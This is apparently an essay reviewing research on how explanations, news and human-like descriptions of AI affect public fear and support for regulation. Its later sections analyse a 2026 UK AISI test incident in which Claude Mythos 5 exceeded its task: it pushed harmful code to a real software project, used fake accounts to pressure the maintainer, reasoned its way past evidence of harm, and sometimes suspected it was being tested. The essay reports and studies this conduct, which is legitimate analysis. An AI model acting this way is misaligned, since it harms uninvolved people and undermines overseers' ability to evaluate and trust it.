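These studies measure the perceived risk of one recommendation from one chatbot. Fears about AI's effect on society involve things like jobs, elections and loss of control, and a pleasant conversation with David is little evidence about any of them. People already separate the two kinds of risk to some extent. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 survey in which 51% of American adults thought AI might harm them personally and 69% thought it might harm people in the United States.

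Users also have more control over a chatbot than over AI as a whole. They can ignore the chatbot's advice or close the window, but they have almost no say in how companies and governments use AI. Reani and colleagues describe an older experiment in which putting human eyes on gambling machines made gambling seem less risky to people who felt powerful and more risky to people who felt powerless. Human-like features could therefore reassure people about a chatbot and alarm them about AI as a whole, though nobody has tested this with LLMs.

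How threatening people find AI can also depend on which human-like quality it is said to have. In four experiments with 2,702 participants, Pauketat and colleagues described an AI as autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient (able to feel), both or neither. Sentience increased how much people saw a mind in the AI more than autonomy did, but autonomy did more to make them see AI in general as a threat. The effect of sentience on threat was inconsistent. If seeing a mind were the main source of fear, sentience should have raised the sense of threat more than autonomy did.

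Ability may also matter. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* describes an experiment in which people watched mock interviews with robots. They saw the very human-like robot as a threat only when the narrator said it could outperform humans. A friendly name and a photo suggest neither independence nor superior ability, so removing them addresses neither source of fear. A plain, nameless program that runs for days without supervision and does a job better than the people it replaces could be much more frightening than David.

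## What explanations, news and warnings do to fear and support for regulation

Fears about jobs, elections or loss of human control probably come more from what people read and hear than from a chatbot's name and manner, so explanations, news stories and warnings may do more to change them. Experiments on such texts have measured concern, trust and political views, but rarely whether people's fears became more accurate.

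### Concern before and after an explanation

*Here's What Happens When You Explain Artificial Intelligence to U.S. Adults* reports a May 2024 survey of 1,067 people by Barna, a research company that studies faith and culture. The share who described AI as "concerning" fell from 51% before reading a short explanation of it to 42% afterwards. Fewer people also called AI scary or untrustworthy, and more called it constructive or good for people.

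The explanation defines AI as technology that lets machines do tasks that usually require human intelligence, such as understanding language and making decisions. The rest lists familiar examples, including next-word prediction on phones, film suggestions on Netflix, Tesla cars and ChatGPT. It contains nothing about how these work or about harm.

This description is anthropomorphic, since it presents machines as able to understand and decide, yet concern fell. The examples may have changed what people pictured when they answered. Someone who had imagined a robot from a film, and then learned that AI also includes software that suggests films, could stop calling AI "concerning" without feeling any differently about either. But Barna suggests that many Americans may have "unwarranted fear" without giving a benchmark, so we can't tell whether 42% is closer to the right figure than 51%.

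Everyone in Barna's survey read the explanation, so there is no control group to show how answers would have changed without it. *Train Yourself as an LLM* had a comparison group, and trust in AI fell almost as much there as it did after the interactive lesson. People who see the same question twice may guess that the researchers expect a different answer the second time. They may also get tired and choose fewer words from a list, although that wouldn't explain why favourable descriptions became more common in Barna's survey. Barna could have avoided the problem by asking everyone only once, with a random half reading the explanation first.

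Explaining AI can also increase concern. In a pilot study Wilson described on the Effective Altruism Forum, people read a three-minute explainer about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Afterwards, 52% were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. The pilot was small, but it makes sense that a text about superintelligence would worry people more than one about Netflix, so whether an explanation reduces concern depends on which kind of AI it covers.

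Since Barna's survey, Americans have become more familiar with AI and view it less favourably. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* reports that the share who consider themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026, while more people came to believe that it does more harm than good. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also finds that people are using AI more and viewing it less favourably. These trends don't show that knowledge or use causes worry, because the news about AI changed over the same period.

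Barna's explanation may have reduced concern but increased overreliance. If fewer people think AI is untrustworthy, fewer may check what ChatGPT tells them, so they may accept more wrong answers. Barna did not test whether this happened.

### News about AI and news about other science

In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) randomly assigned 1,491 members of a representative US panel to read three short news items about AI or, for comparison, three about other scientific advances. The study ran in March and April 2024. After each item, participants rated on a five-point scale how much they trusted the advance, how afraid and how excited it made them, how well they understood it and whether it could benefit humanity.

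People trusted the AI advances less in all three fields. The table shows each gap in standard deviations and how much of it the researchers' analysis attributes to the other ratings.

| | Linguistics | Medicine | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI news | What GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can do | Software that detects cervical cancer in images | Relationships with chatbots such as Replika |
| Other news | How babies learn language through rhythm | An mRNA treatment for ovarian cancer | The brain chemistry of romantic love |
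| Gap in trust | 0.75 | 0.23 | 1.22 |
| Through more fear | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Through less excitement | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Through less perceived benefit | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Through poorer understanding | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Through none of these | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.44 |

Fear accounted for about 16% of the trust gap in linguistics, 10% in dating and 7% in medicine, where the figure could be due to chance. Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements*, a summary for general readers, calls fear the biggest factor lowering trust in linguistics. It was the biggest of the four factors measured, but together they explained less than half of that gap. In dating, fear accounted for slightly more mistrust in absolute terms than in linguistics, and doubts about the benefit to society accounted for much more. People may also have feared GPT-4 because they already distrusted it.

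The items also differ in more ways than whether they involve AI. Trusting a discovery about how babies learn means believing it, whereas trusting GPT-4 might mean relying on what it writes. Romance with a chatbot and the chemistry of love are even less alike. The two medical items are the best matched, because both describe progress against a cancer, and they produced by far the smallest gap. Much of the mistrust in the other two fields may therefore be a reaction to the particular stories rather than to AI.

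Even the medical gap came almost entirely from women. Men trusted the AI screening about as much as the mRNA treatment (a gap of 0.03 standard deviations), but the gap among women was about 0.35. Both stories were about cancers that affect women, so women may have thought harder about whether they would want software to examine them.

In the experiment, people who read news about AI trusted what they read less than people who read news about something else. Because everyone read some news, the experiment doesn't show that reading about AI lowers trust. It also doesn't show whether the first group's mistrust was misplaced, because the researchers did not compare anyone's trust with how well the cancer software or GPT-4 performs.

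### Articles about benefits and risks

In May 2024, American researchers tested how news articles about AI affect readers. They recruited more than 3,000 adults, matched to the US census on characteristics such as age and education. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. One group read nothing more, and the others read a mock news article of just over 400 words about either the benefits or the risks of AI. Both articles covered the same topics. On education, for example, one described lessons tailored to each pupil, and the other warned that pupils might never learn to write.

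| Change compared with the definition alone, on seven-point scales | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| Expected effect on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Belief that benefits outweigh risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No clear change | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand future problems before releasing more AI | No clear change | +0.31 |
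| Trust in science to solve problems | No clear change | −0.22 |

The risks article worsened people's expectations about four times as much as it strengthened their support for regulation. Some may have wanted regulation already, and others may have come to fear AI without believing that the government could control it. (The researchers report the same changes in support for developing AI further as in the second row, to two decimal places, which may be a copying error.)

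The benefits article made people more hopeful without clearly reducing their support for regulation. That is reassuring for anyone who worries that correcting inflated fear will make people stop caring about safety rules. But the articles about benefits and risks were both advocacy, so the experiment shows how far one-sided messages can move people, not what a fair account of AI would do.

The effects may also be smaller than they look. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the comparison group had no article to read, so impatient people remained in it. People also answered immediately after reading. In an earlier experiment with single-sentence messages, support for developing AI was 59% after a positive message, 55% after a negative one and 58% with neither.

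### Extinction and present-day harms

The risks article made people gloomier about AI in general, as did the packet of risk articles in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*. Some critics of AI safety campaigns worry that stories about human extinction draw attention away from harms already happening, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. If they are right, a warning about extinction could inflate that fear while making people complacent about better-documented dangers.

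*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Participants saw either no headlines or five headlines with opening lines about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same for every topic.

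Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They had no consistent effect on ratings of immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who saw the headlines rated the impact of immediate harms lower, by 0.42 points out of 10, which just missed significance after correction for multiple tests. But they also rated those harms as more likely, by 0.36 points, a difference that was much less certain after correction.

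The third experiment is the best guide because it was the largest and each person rated several harms of each kind, whereas earlier participants rated only one. Both ratings of immediate harms rose slightly, by amounts that could easily be due to chance. Judging from the published *p*-values, the headlines could not have lowered either rating by more than about 0.2 points out of 10. This is good evidence against the headlines causing a large immediate distraction from these harms.

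This evidence doesn't rule out every kind of distraction. People can rate two dangers as high without choosing between them, but parliaments and newspapers have to choose because their time and front-page space are limited. Five headlines are also far less exposure than months of coverage. Hoes and Gilardi asked about support for AI governance in their second experiment, but the main text of their article doesn't report the effect, so the largest set of experiments on existential warnings provides little evidence about support for regulation.

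Even without any headlines, people distinguished between immediate and existential harms, rating immediate ones as more likely but expecting both to have a similar impact if they happened. The headlines raised one concern and left the other roughly unchanged. An explanation might be able to reduce a poorly supported fear without reducing a well-supported one, but nobody has shown that yet.

### An invented politician in three countries

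Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024 for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. The survey began with a quiz about automation and AI, which paid a small amount for a correct answer to one randomly chosen question. Only about 12% of respondents came close when estimating the number of industrial robots per 1,000 workers in their country, and most guessed too high. This is one of the few beliefs in this research that can be checked against a known figure, though someone can overestimate the number of robots without being afraid of them.

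Participants also had to choose among three descriptions of how LLMs work: prediction techniques (the right answer), a fixed set of rules, and a form of intelligence that copies how the human brain works. Only 24% chose prediction, less than the third expected from guessing. So most people do lack the basic fact that a mechanistic description of an LLM would give them.

The researchers tested the effect of political statements rather than the effect of learning such facts. They randomly assigned about 71% of participants to read a statement by one of three invented politicians. The optimistic politician predicted new jobs and promised to promote AI, the pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one called the future uncertain and promised to do both. The other participants read no statement, and 64% of them wanted politicians to intervene on automation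 and AI.

| Change compared with no statement, in percentage points | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses when giving reasons | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign a petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | No clear change |

People's views moved in the direction of the statement they had read. Some of this shift may be recall, because participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue. The statements mostly changed the minds of people who initially disagreed with them. For example, the optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic. The study detected no difference in reaction between people who knew little about AI and those who knew more, so it provides no evidence that knowledge protects people from political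 messages.

The politician's pessimistic statement increased demand for political action without making people think they were more likely to lose their own jobs. Readers seem to have been thinking about other workers or the economy as a whole. A researcher who measured only this demand might have wrongly concluded that the statement had made people fear for their own jobs.

The effects on particular policies are harder to explain by fear or hope. Support for redistribution rose by similar amounts after all three statements, and there were weaker signs of the same pattern for regulation and education. Even the optimistic politician, who had reduced demand for intervention in general, seems to have slightly increased support for these policies. Perhaps hearing any politician discuss AI makes people see it as a political problem and choose more items from a list of solutions.

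None of the statements made people more willing to act. Among those who read none, 45% said they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org, and the optimistic and balanced statements lowered that share. Only about 3% of all participants actually signed. The researchers could not link those signatures to the statements, so the table shows effects on what people said they would do.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that talking to the public about extinction won't build the movement needed to win stronger AI policy. The three-country experiment suggests that a more concrete message may not be enough either. The pessimistic politician talked about jobs, which people already worried about, and this persuaded them that the government should act but didn't make them more willing to sign a petition.

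The effects on policy views did not last. When the researchers resurveyed 2,991 of the participants about two months later, those who had read different statements no longer differed in whether they wanted politicians to intervene (*p* = 0.80). A rough calculation suggests that a sample this size would probably have detected the original effects if they had persisted in full, but could easily have missed effects half as large. Between the two surveys, Donald Trump won the US election and the German government collapsed, which may have outweighed the influence of three paragraphs attributed to a fictional politician. Battiston and colleagues note that factual information usually has longer-lasting effects than this kind of prompting, but they did not test any.

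### Support from fear and support from information

Two people can give the same survey answer in support of a rule for very different reasons. Suppose Maria and Tom both want the government to license chatbots that give medical advice. Maria has read an audit showing that a chatbot gives dangerous answers to 2 in 100 questions about drug doses, and she thinks licensing would force companies to fix them. Tom has seen a frightening film about AI and wants the government to do something.

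An experimenter could tell Maria and Tom apart by correcting the information. If the auditors withdrew their figure, or a trial showed that licensing made no difference, Maria would have a reason to change her mind, but Tom would not. The experimenter could also ask about several rules. Maria has learned something relevant to medical chatbots but not to, say, taxing robots, whereas Tom might support rules on both. Fear and information can also work together. What Maria learned may well frighten her, and her fear would be reasonable if it were in proportion to what the audit found.

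None of these experiments tested support in this way, but Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) provide some indirect evidence in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. They assigned 2,142 Americans to read about the energy AI could save, the energy it uses, or neither. Participants then answered on scales from −100 to 100.

The message about energy use lowered people's ratings of AI's effect on the environment by 29 points, as it might if they had learned something relevant. It also raised support for environmental regulation of AI companies by about 5 points, from an average of 42 among people who saw no message. But it made people 11 points more negative about AI's effect on humanity. Electricity use is only a small part of that question, so this shift looks more like a general change of mood than a conclusion drawn from the facts.

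The message about energy savings had a narrower effect. It raised support for government subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15 points without clearly changing views of AI's effect on humanity. Brodeur and colleagues suggest this is because the message was mostly about energy in buildings, while the other was about AI in general. A writer who wants to inform people about one harm without making them more negative about AI in general may do better to describe the particular system that causes it.

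The evidence on regulation is weak. The *p*-value for the 5-point rise was 0.027 in a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.054. The message about energy savings lowered support for regulation by about 4 points, but the drop was not significant even in a one-sided test.

All the messages made people feel less informed about AI and the environment, by 4 to 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, perhaps because they realised that the subject was more complicated than they had thought. By contrast, viewers of the video on next-word prediction became more confident in their ability to use LLMs. This difference suggests that a short text can teach people something without making them overconfident.

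Surveys also suggest that much support for regulation doesn't depend on fear. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) analyses a survey that asked about the European Union's rules. In its model, estimated support for legal requirements specific to AI was 93% among people who thought existing rules were not strict enough, and still 73% among those who thought them too strict. Strong concern that AI could become uncontrollable varied much more, with an estimated chance of 60% among people who wanted stricter rules and 29% among those who thought the rules appropriate.

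Few of those opinions can have come from knowing what the rules say. The share who had not heard of the EU's regulations was 93% among people with no interest in AI and 60% among those who were very interested. If someone who has never heard of a law says it is too weak, the answer probably reflects how they feel about AI or government. These findings are also correlations, so worry about AI could lead people to judge the rules too weak, or distrust of the rules could make AI seem more dangerous.

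Information about remedies may affect support for regulation as much as information about dangers. In a master's project at the University of Oxford, 1,200 Americans read messages about existential risk that appealed to different emotions. Fear was a major factor in support for pausing AI development. It also mattered for support for regulation, but the belief that regulation would work seemed to matter more. If that link is causal, a campaigner could win support for a rule by explaining how it would reduce a danger, without making the danger sound worse. Readers could also evaluate that explanation more easily than a feeling of dread.

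A purely frightening message may do harm even when it increases support for regulation. The mock article about risks slightly strengthened support for federal regulation and lowered trust in science by about the same amount. Regulators will need scientists to test AI systems and explain the results, so a public that trusts scientists less may be harder to protect and reassure.

### Reliance and fear in the same people

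No published experiment appears to have given people one explanation of AI and then measured both how much they relied on its right and wrong answers and how much they feared it. Researchers who study reliance have mostly asked about trust instead of fear, and those who study fear have mostly not given people AI answers to accept or reject.

Brodeur and colleagues came fairly close to testing this, because they asked the same people about using AI and about its effects. The message about energy use made people less inclined to use AI in future and more pessimistic about its effect on humanity. The message about energy savings had no clear effect on either, though it made people more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription. But the researchers did not test whether people could spot a wrong answer, so the study doesn't show whether either message would help people use AI better.

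*Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (2026) gave twelve people the same questionnaire before and after a two-day workshop. Their average trust in advice from chatbots fell from 3.33 to 2.92 out of 5, while their general attitude to AI improved from 3.23 to 3.59. A good explanation should aim for this combination, although the study was very small. The attitude questions included whether AI is dangerous, so part of the improvement may reflect less fear.

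The workshop had only 12 participants, and the whole fall in trust is equivalent to five of them each lowering their rating by one point. There was no comparison group, and the participants spent two days with the researchers, which is very different from reading a page or watching a video. The attitude score also combines beliefs about AI's dangers with beliefs about its benefits, so it could have improved without anyone becoming less afraid. People who trust advice less may also reject more of the right answers, as the Estonian students did. Still, the workshop suggests that people can become warier of a chatbot's advice while thinking better of AI in general, so a larger experiment would be worth running.

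*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tests something much closer to a public message. People said what they believed about a topic and how much they trusted AI in general, both before and after talking to an LLM meant to change their minds. Some saw a short warning right before the conversation. In one of the studies, a third group was also told what the LLM in their conversation was meant to achieve, which gave them something specific to watch for.

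This design could show whether a warning that protects people from one manipulative chatbot also makes them distrust AI in general. It can't show whether people get better at telling good arguments from bad unless the LLM sometimes argues for something true. To cover both errors, the researchers could have the LLM argue for a true claim with half the participants and a false one with the rest, then ask everyone how likely they think several specific harms are.

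## How to describe a real AI safety incident to the public

Most of the texts in these experiments described AI in general. Anyone who explains AI safety to the public also has to explain real incidents. Readers then want to know what a particular system did and whether the chatbot on their phone might do the same. One incident happened in July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body.

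### What happened in July 2026

UK AISI asked seven AI models to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. According to its *Incident Report*, staff ran the test 122 times, and in 10 of those runs a model acted over the internet against real, uninvolved people or organisations. Nine of the 10 runs involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and the other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but a human reviewer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of these actions caused real-world harm.

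AISI's staff deliberately made the conditions permissive. They gave the models internet access, switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, and did not specifically tell the models not to misuse the internet or trick people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible within the rules. AISI accepts that its choices partly enabled the behaviour, but points out that the behaviour also occurred in some runs where the model had the instructions it needed.

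Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the same conditions and adds that the actions "impacted real people and organizations". This is compatible with AISI's finding of no harm, but somebody still had to deal with the harmful code and the messages from invented people. A writer who reports only that there was no harm leaves this out.

### What the replays found

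Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI later recreated the worst case in a simulation with no internet access (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They restarted the model from a summary of its work up to the moment before it submitted the code, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 carried on in every replay. But when the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that carrying on would harm a real person and exceed its task.

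An explicit instruction not to attack worked much better, though not every time. The researchers built 100 new simulated scenarios to see whether the behaviour would recur.

| What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|
| July runs with action against outsiders, all models | 10 of 122 (8%) |
| July runs with action against outsiders, Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 (21%) |
| Replays in which Mythos 5 carried on despite 16 pieces of added information | 25 of 25 (100%) |
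| The same replays with an instruction not to attack | 3 of 25 (12%) |
| New scenarios in which Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider | 60% of 500 runs |

A journalist could truthfully write that Mythos 5 did this kind of thing 21% of the time, 60% of the time or every time, depending on the test. The replays began when the model was about to submit the code, so they measure only whether it would continue what it had started. The new scenarios began with a record of failed attempts, which may have made drastic solutions more likely. The runs in the July test weren't independent, because some models found and used material that earlier ones had left online, so even the 21% is only a rough guide. None of these figures is the chance that a chatbot will do something similar while helping someone book a holiday.

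Other models behaved very differently in the new scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver harmful code in 32% of runs, although it usually stated in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated. Anthropic's Opus 5 did so in 1% and its Opus 5.5 in none. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped its newer models improve, while AISI can't rule out that they behaved well because they recognised a test. In 2% of runs, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of whether it acts as people intend. The newer Anthropic models considered this far more often.

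### The same incident in three versions

The three versions below are illustrations. Nobody has tested them on readers, so the reactions suggested after each one are guesses. One way to tell the story is in terms of intention:

> An AI turned on innocent people when it couldn't win a game. Claude Mythos 5 wanted to beat a hacking challenge, so it decided to trick a real software developer into accepting dangerous code. When people saw through the plan, it lied to them and invented supporters. It had convinced itself that its victim wasn't real.

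A reader might conclude that Mythos 5 always wants to win at other people's expense and would try to anywhere, even on a home computer. She might also stop trusting its everyday answers, reasoning that if it lied here, it could lie about anything. Or its cunning might impress her so that she trusts its facts more, just as people who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent took more of its advice. The model gets all the blame because the story doesn't show anyone else making a choice.

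Some real headlines came close to this version, including Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026). The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the AI acted "all without human instruction". That is true of the deception, which AISI never asked for, but people set the task and provided the internet access.

A writer who wants to avoid all this might go to the other extreme:

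> In July 2026, researchers tested Claude Mythos 5, a program that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. During the test, it produced some text the researchers had not expected.

Both sentences are true, but a reader would probably conclude that nothing dangerous had happened and that there was nothing for anyone to be responsible for. He couldn't know that other software had carried out some of the model's output as actions on the internet. He might trust the chatbot's everyday answers less because he had learned that it only predicts text, or he might see no reason to change his habits.

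A more detailed version gives the task, the actions, how often they recurred and who set the conditions:

> In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested whether AI models could find hidden data in a simulated network. It gave the models internet access, switched off safety filters and gave no specific instruction against tricking people. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the task and acted against real people or organisations in 9 of its 43 attempts. In the worst case, it submitted harmful code to a public software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. A reviewer refused, and the institute found no evidence of harm. When researchers replayed that case in a simulation, Mythos 5 carried on even after they added evidence that the maintainer was real. The test did not measure how accurate the model's everyday answers are.

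This reader can see that the danger was real and arose under particular conditions. The last sentence discourages her from treating the incident as evidence about recipes or tax advice. She might blame AISI too much, though, because the text lists three of its choices and none of Anthropic's. The account would be fairer if it added that Anthropic trained the model and that some other models never did this in similar simulations.

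The detailed version is the longest, but the test conditions can fit in a headline, which is all many people will read. "AI model targeted real software project in UK test with safety filters off" mentions them and is shorter than the headline in Tech Times UK.

The three versions differ in content as well as wording. Removing human terms from neutral articles barely changed readers' opinions, so the missing facts may matter more here than the verbs.

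### The case for operational language

Several researchers want writers to stop using human terms for AI. Bender and Inie (2026) make the case for general readers in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Nanna Inie led the experiment on sixteen invented products. They published a longer paper on the subject with Zukerman in *First Monday* in February 2026. Glessmer (2026), who writes about university teaching, cites that paper and plans to say "AI products" instead of "AI tools" as a reminder that companies sell them for profit.

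One reason to avoid describing AI in mental terms is accuracy. Bender and Inie object even to words for mental failures, such as "ignore", because only something that can pay attention can ignore anything. By that standard, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) implies that the model has a mind, even while criticising it.

Making the AI the subject of every sentence also obscures accountability, because it leaves out the people who built and used it. Brookings recommends that laws name every organisation involved, use operational verbs such as "detect", "classify" and "rank", and keep "decide" for what a person or institution does. A rule would say which contractor uses a face-matching program, who trained it, and on what data, instead of saying "AI verifies identity".

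The July incident supports the point about accountability. AISI chose to allow internet access, and Anthropic chose how to train the model, but neither choice appears in the intention version. Companies can also leave out their own role. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that Anthropic called Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". This criticism is frank, but on its own it blames the model without mentioning the company that trained it.

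However, operational language doesn't guarantee accountability. The text-predictor version contains no human terms, but it obscures who was responsible at least as much as the intention version does.

Writers can also go too far in making people the subject. Willison (2026) wrote on his technology blog that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies". This puts the responsibility on an institution that can answer for it. But it could also suggest that a careless setup was the whole problem and that any model would have done the same, when the rates in the new scenarios ranged from 60% to zero.

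Bender and Inie suggest asking who is using a model and for what, and replacing "good at" with "good for". These suggestions work well for a translation program, but less well for Mythos 5. AISI's staff were using it to find data in a simulated network, and nobody was using it to pressure a software developer. A description of only the intended use would leave out why the incident made the news.

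Bender and Inie could reply that AISI ran the program and should answer for everything it did, just as a factory owner answers for a faulty machine. That settles much of the question of responsibility, but someone running a similar program still wouldn't know whether theirs has the same fault.

### The case for intentional language

The main argument for intentional language is that, like Dennett's intentional stance, it helps people predict what capable systems will do. AISI's researchers apply something like that stance to Mythos 5 when they suggest that it engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning it tended to reason towards conclusions that let it finish the task, whatever the evidence.

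Researchers can test this comparison with people. If Mythos 5 were just bad at weighing evidence, its mistakes should point in both directions, and less capable models should make more of them. Järviniemi and colleagues asked several models whether the maintainer was real and found 15 kinds of invalid argument in their answers. All 15 supported the false conclusion that the maintainer was part of the simulation, and Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did. For instance, it argued that a responsible test wouldn't target a stranger, so the maintainer couldn't be one. It also cited the date, 2026, as evidence that its surroundings were fake, although Anthropic had released it in June of that year.

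This is good but not conclusive evidence of a bias. The maintainer was real, so the researchers may have been less likely to notice a bad argument for the right answer. They also acknowledge that they relied heavily on the models' own reasoning and answers, which may not reflect what caused the behaviour.

If a model engages in motivated reasoning, practical obstacles may be more likely to stop it than learning that somebody could get hurt. The new scenarios fit this. When Mythos 5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, while Opus 5 mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. If this explanation is right, Mythos 5 would probably act against outsiders more often where doing so was easier. "It predicts text" is equally true of both models, so readers can't infer this difference from it.

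Supporters of operational language can reply that these predictions don't require a motive. Readers can predict the same behaviour from the sentence "Mythos 5 produced faulty arguments that favoured finishing the task", which doesn't imply that Mythos 5 wanted anything.

Writers can also point out that treating Mythos 5 as a person would have led to a bad prediction. Most people who say that an act would hurt a stranger will hesitate before doing it. Mythos 5 said so when asked, but carried on when it was working on the task. The researchers suspect that its safety training carried over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks, though the same behavior in a person would look like hypocrisy or malice. Anyone who had checked its safety by asking what it thought of the plan would have been wrongly reassured.

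Specialists and the public can also understand the same term differently. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni argue in *Strategic polysemy in AI discourse* (2026; abstract on the blog Language Log) that words such as "agent" and "hallucination" combine a narrow technical meaning with broader human associations. "Motivated reasoning" has the same problem. AISI's researchers define it and put "motivations" in quotation marks, but a newspaper may keep the phrase and drop the definition.

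The educator Stephen Downes (2026) doubts that describing AI in human terms fools anyone. People talk this way about pets, appliances and the weather, and he asks whether they are making claims about what those things are or just using familiar words. His argument is convincing for the weather, because everyone knows that a storm isn't angry. People know less about LLMs, and most respondents to Battiston and colleagues' survey didn't know that the models work by prediction.

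Human terms can also help researchers ask a useful question. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in August, AISI did not yet know "when the agent understood it was taking real world action". The replays addressed part of this by testing whether Mythos 5 would stop if it had clear evidence that the maintainer was real, and it did not stop. A writer can report that result without deciding whether the model "understood" anything.

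This suggests that a public account should use plain verbs for what the model did, such as "submitted" and "carried on", and name the people who set the conditions. Bender and Inie might object even to "submitted", since it makes the model the actor. But without such verbs, it is hard to explain that one model did something another didn't. Words for motives, such as "wanted", are best kept for hypotheses that are presented with their evidence.

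### What "it only predicts the next word" leaves out

Brookings explains that LLMs "produce the next most likely output or action" based on their training and settings. Writers often shorten this to "it only predicts the next word". That phrase reasonably describes how developers begin to train an LLM, but it is a mistake to treat it as a limit on what the system can do.

In the first stage of training, developers adjust the model to reduce its loss, which for a single word is

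loss = −ln *p*,

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. The formula rewards good predictions, but it doesn't restrict how the model arrives at them.

Suppose a text lists 30 prices, followed by "The total is". A model that has learned only what totals usually look like might give the right number a probability of one in a thousand, for a training loss of 6.9. A model that can add up the prices might give it a probability of 99%, for a loss of 0.01. Training to predict text can therefore reward a model for learning arithmetic. The model may not learn it, but saying that a model "only" predicts text wrongly suggests that it can't.

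The phrase also leaves out later training, when developers train models to carry out tasks. AISI's researchers suspect that the trouble with Mythos 5 began there, because this training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusions help them complete a task, true or not. They call their evidence indirect because they lack information about how Anthropic trained the model. If they are right, a reader who knows only about next-word prediction has missed the part of the training that best explains the incident.

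What people connect to the model also matters. A chatbot's answer stays on the screen until somebody acts on it, but other software can carry out an agent's output immediately. In July, that output included messages to real people.

Bender and Inie write that a system would not be intelligent even if it flawlessly performed a task that usually requires intelligence. Someone can accept this and still think the system is dangerous, because a fake account it runs can deceive a maintainer whether or not the system is intelligent.

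A better short explanation might be: "Its developers trained it first to predict text and then to complete tasks, and other software can carry out what it writes. People have to test it to find out what it can do." This still explains why a chatbot can produce a made-up reference as fluently as a real one, without suggesting that the system is harmless.

### Calmer but no more accurate

Calming people by understating what AI can do does not correct their fear. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that Mythos 5 would act against outsiders in a test like AISI's. The July runs provide a rough benchmark of 21%, so her estimate is 9 points too high. If she then reads that the model only predicts the next word and lowers her estimate to 1%, she will be much less worried, but her estimate will be 20 points too low.

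The same reader may also fear that her own chatbot will attack someone while it helps her write an email. The July figures don't measure that risk, but facts about the conditions could still help. Public models normally have the filters that AISI switched off, and in August AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. Anthropic also used Claude to review 9.2 million of its own transcripts. The review found four serious incidents that Anthropic already knew about, all from another organisation's tests, and no others as severe.

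Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed one of those four incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable. They also cite incidents involving models from OpenAI, Meta and Google, so a writer shouldn't present what happened in July as isolated. But a reader who knew all this could worry less about her email and more about companies that give AI agents difficult tasks, open internet access and little supervision.
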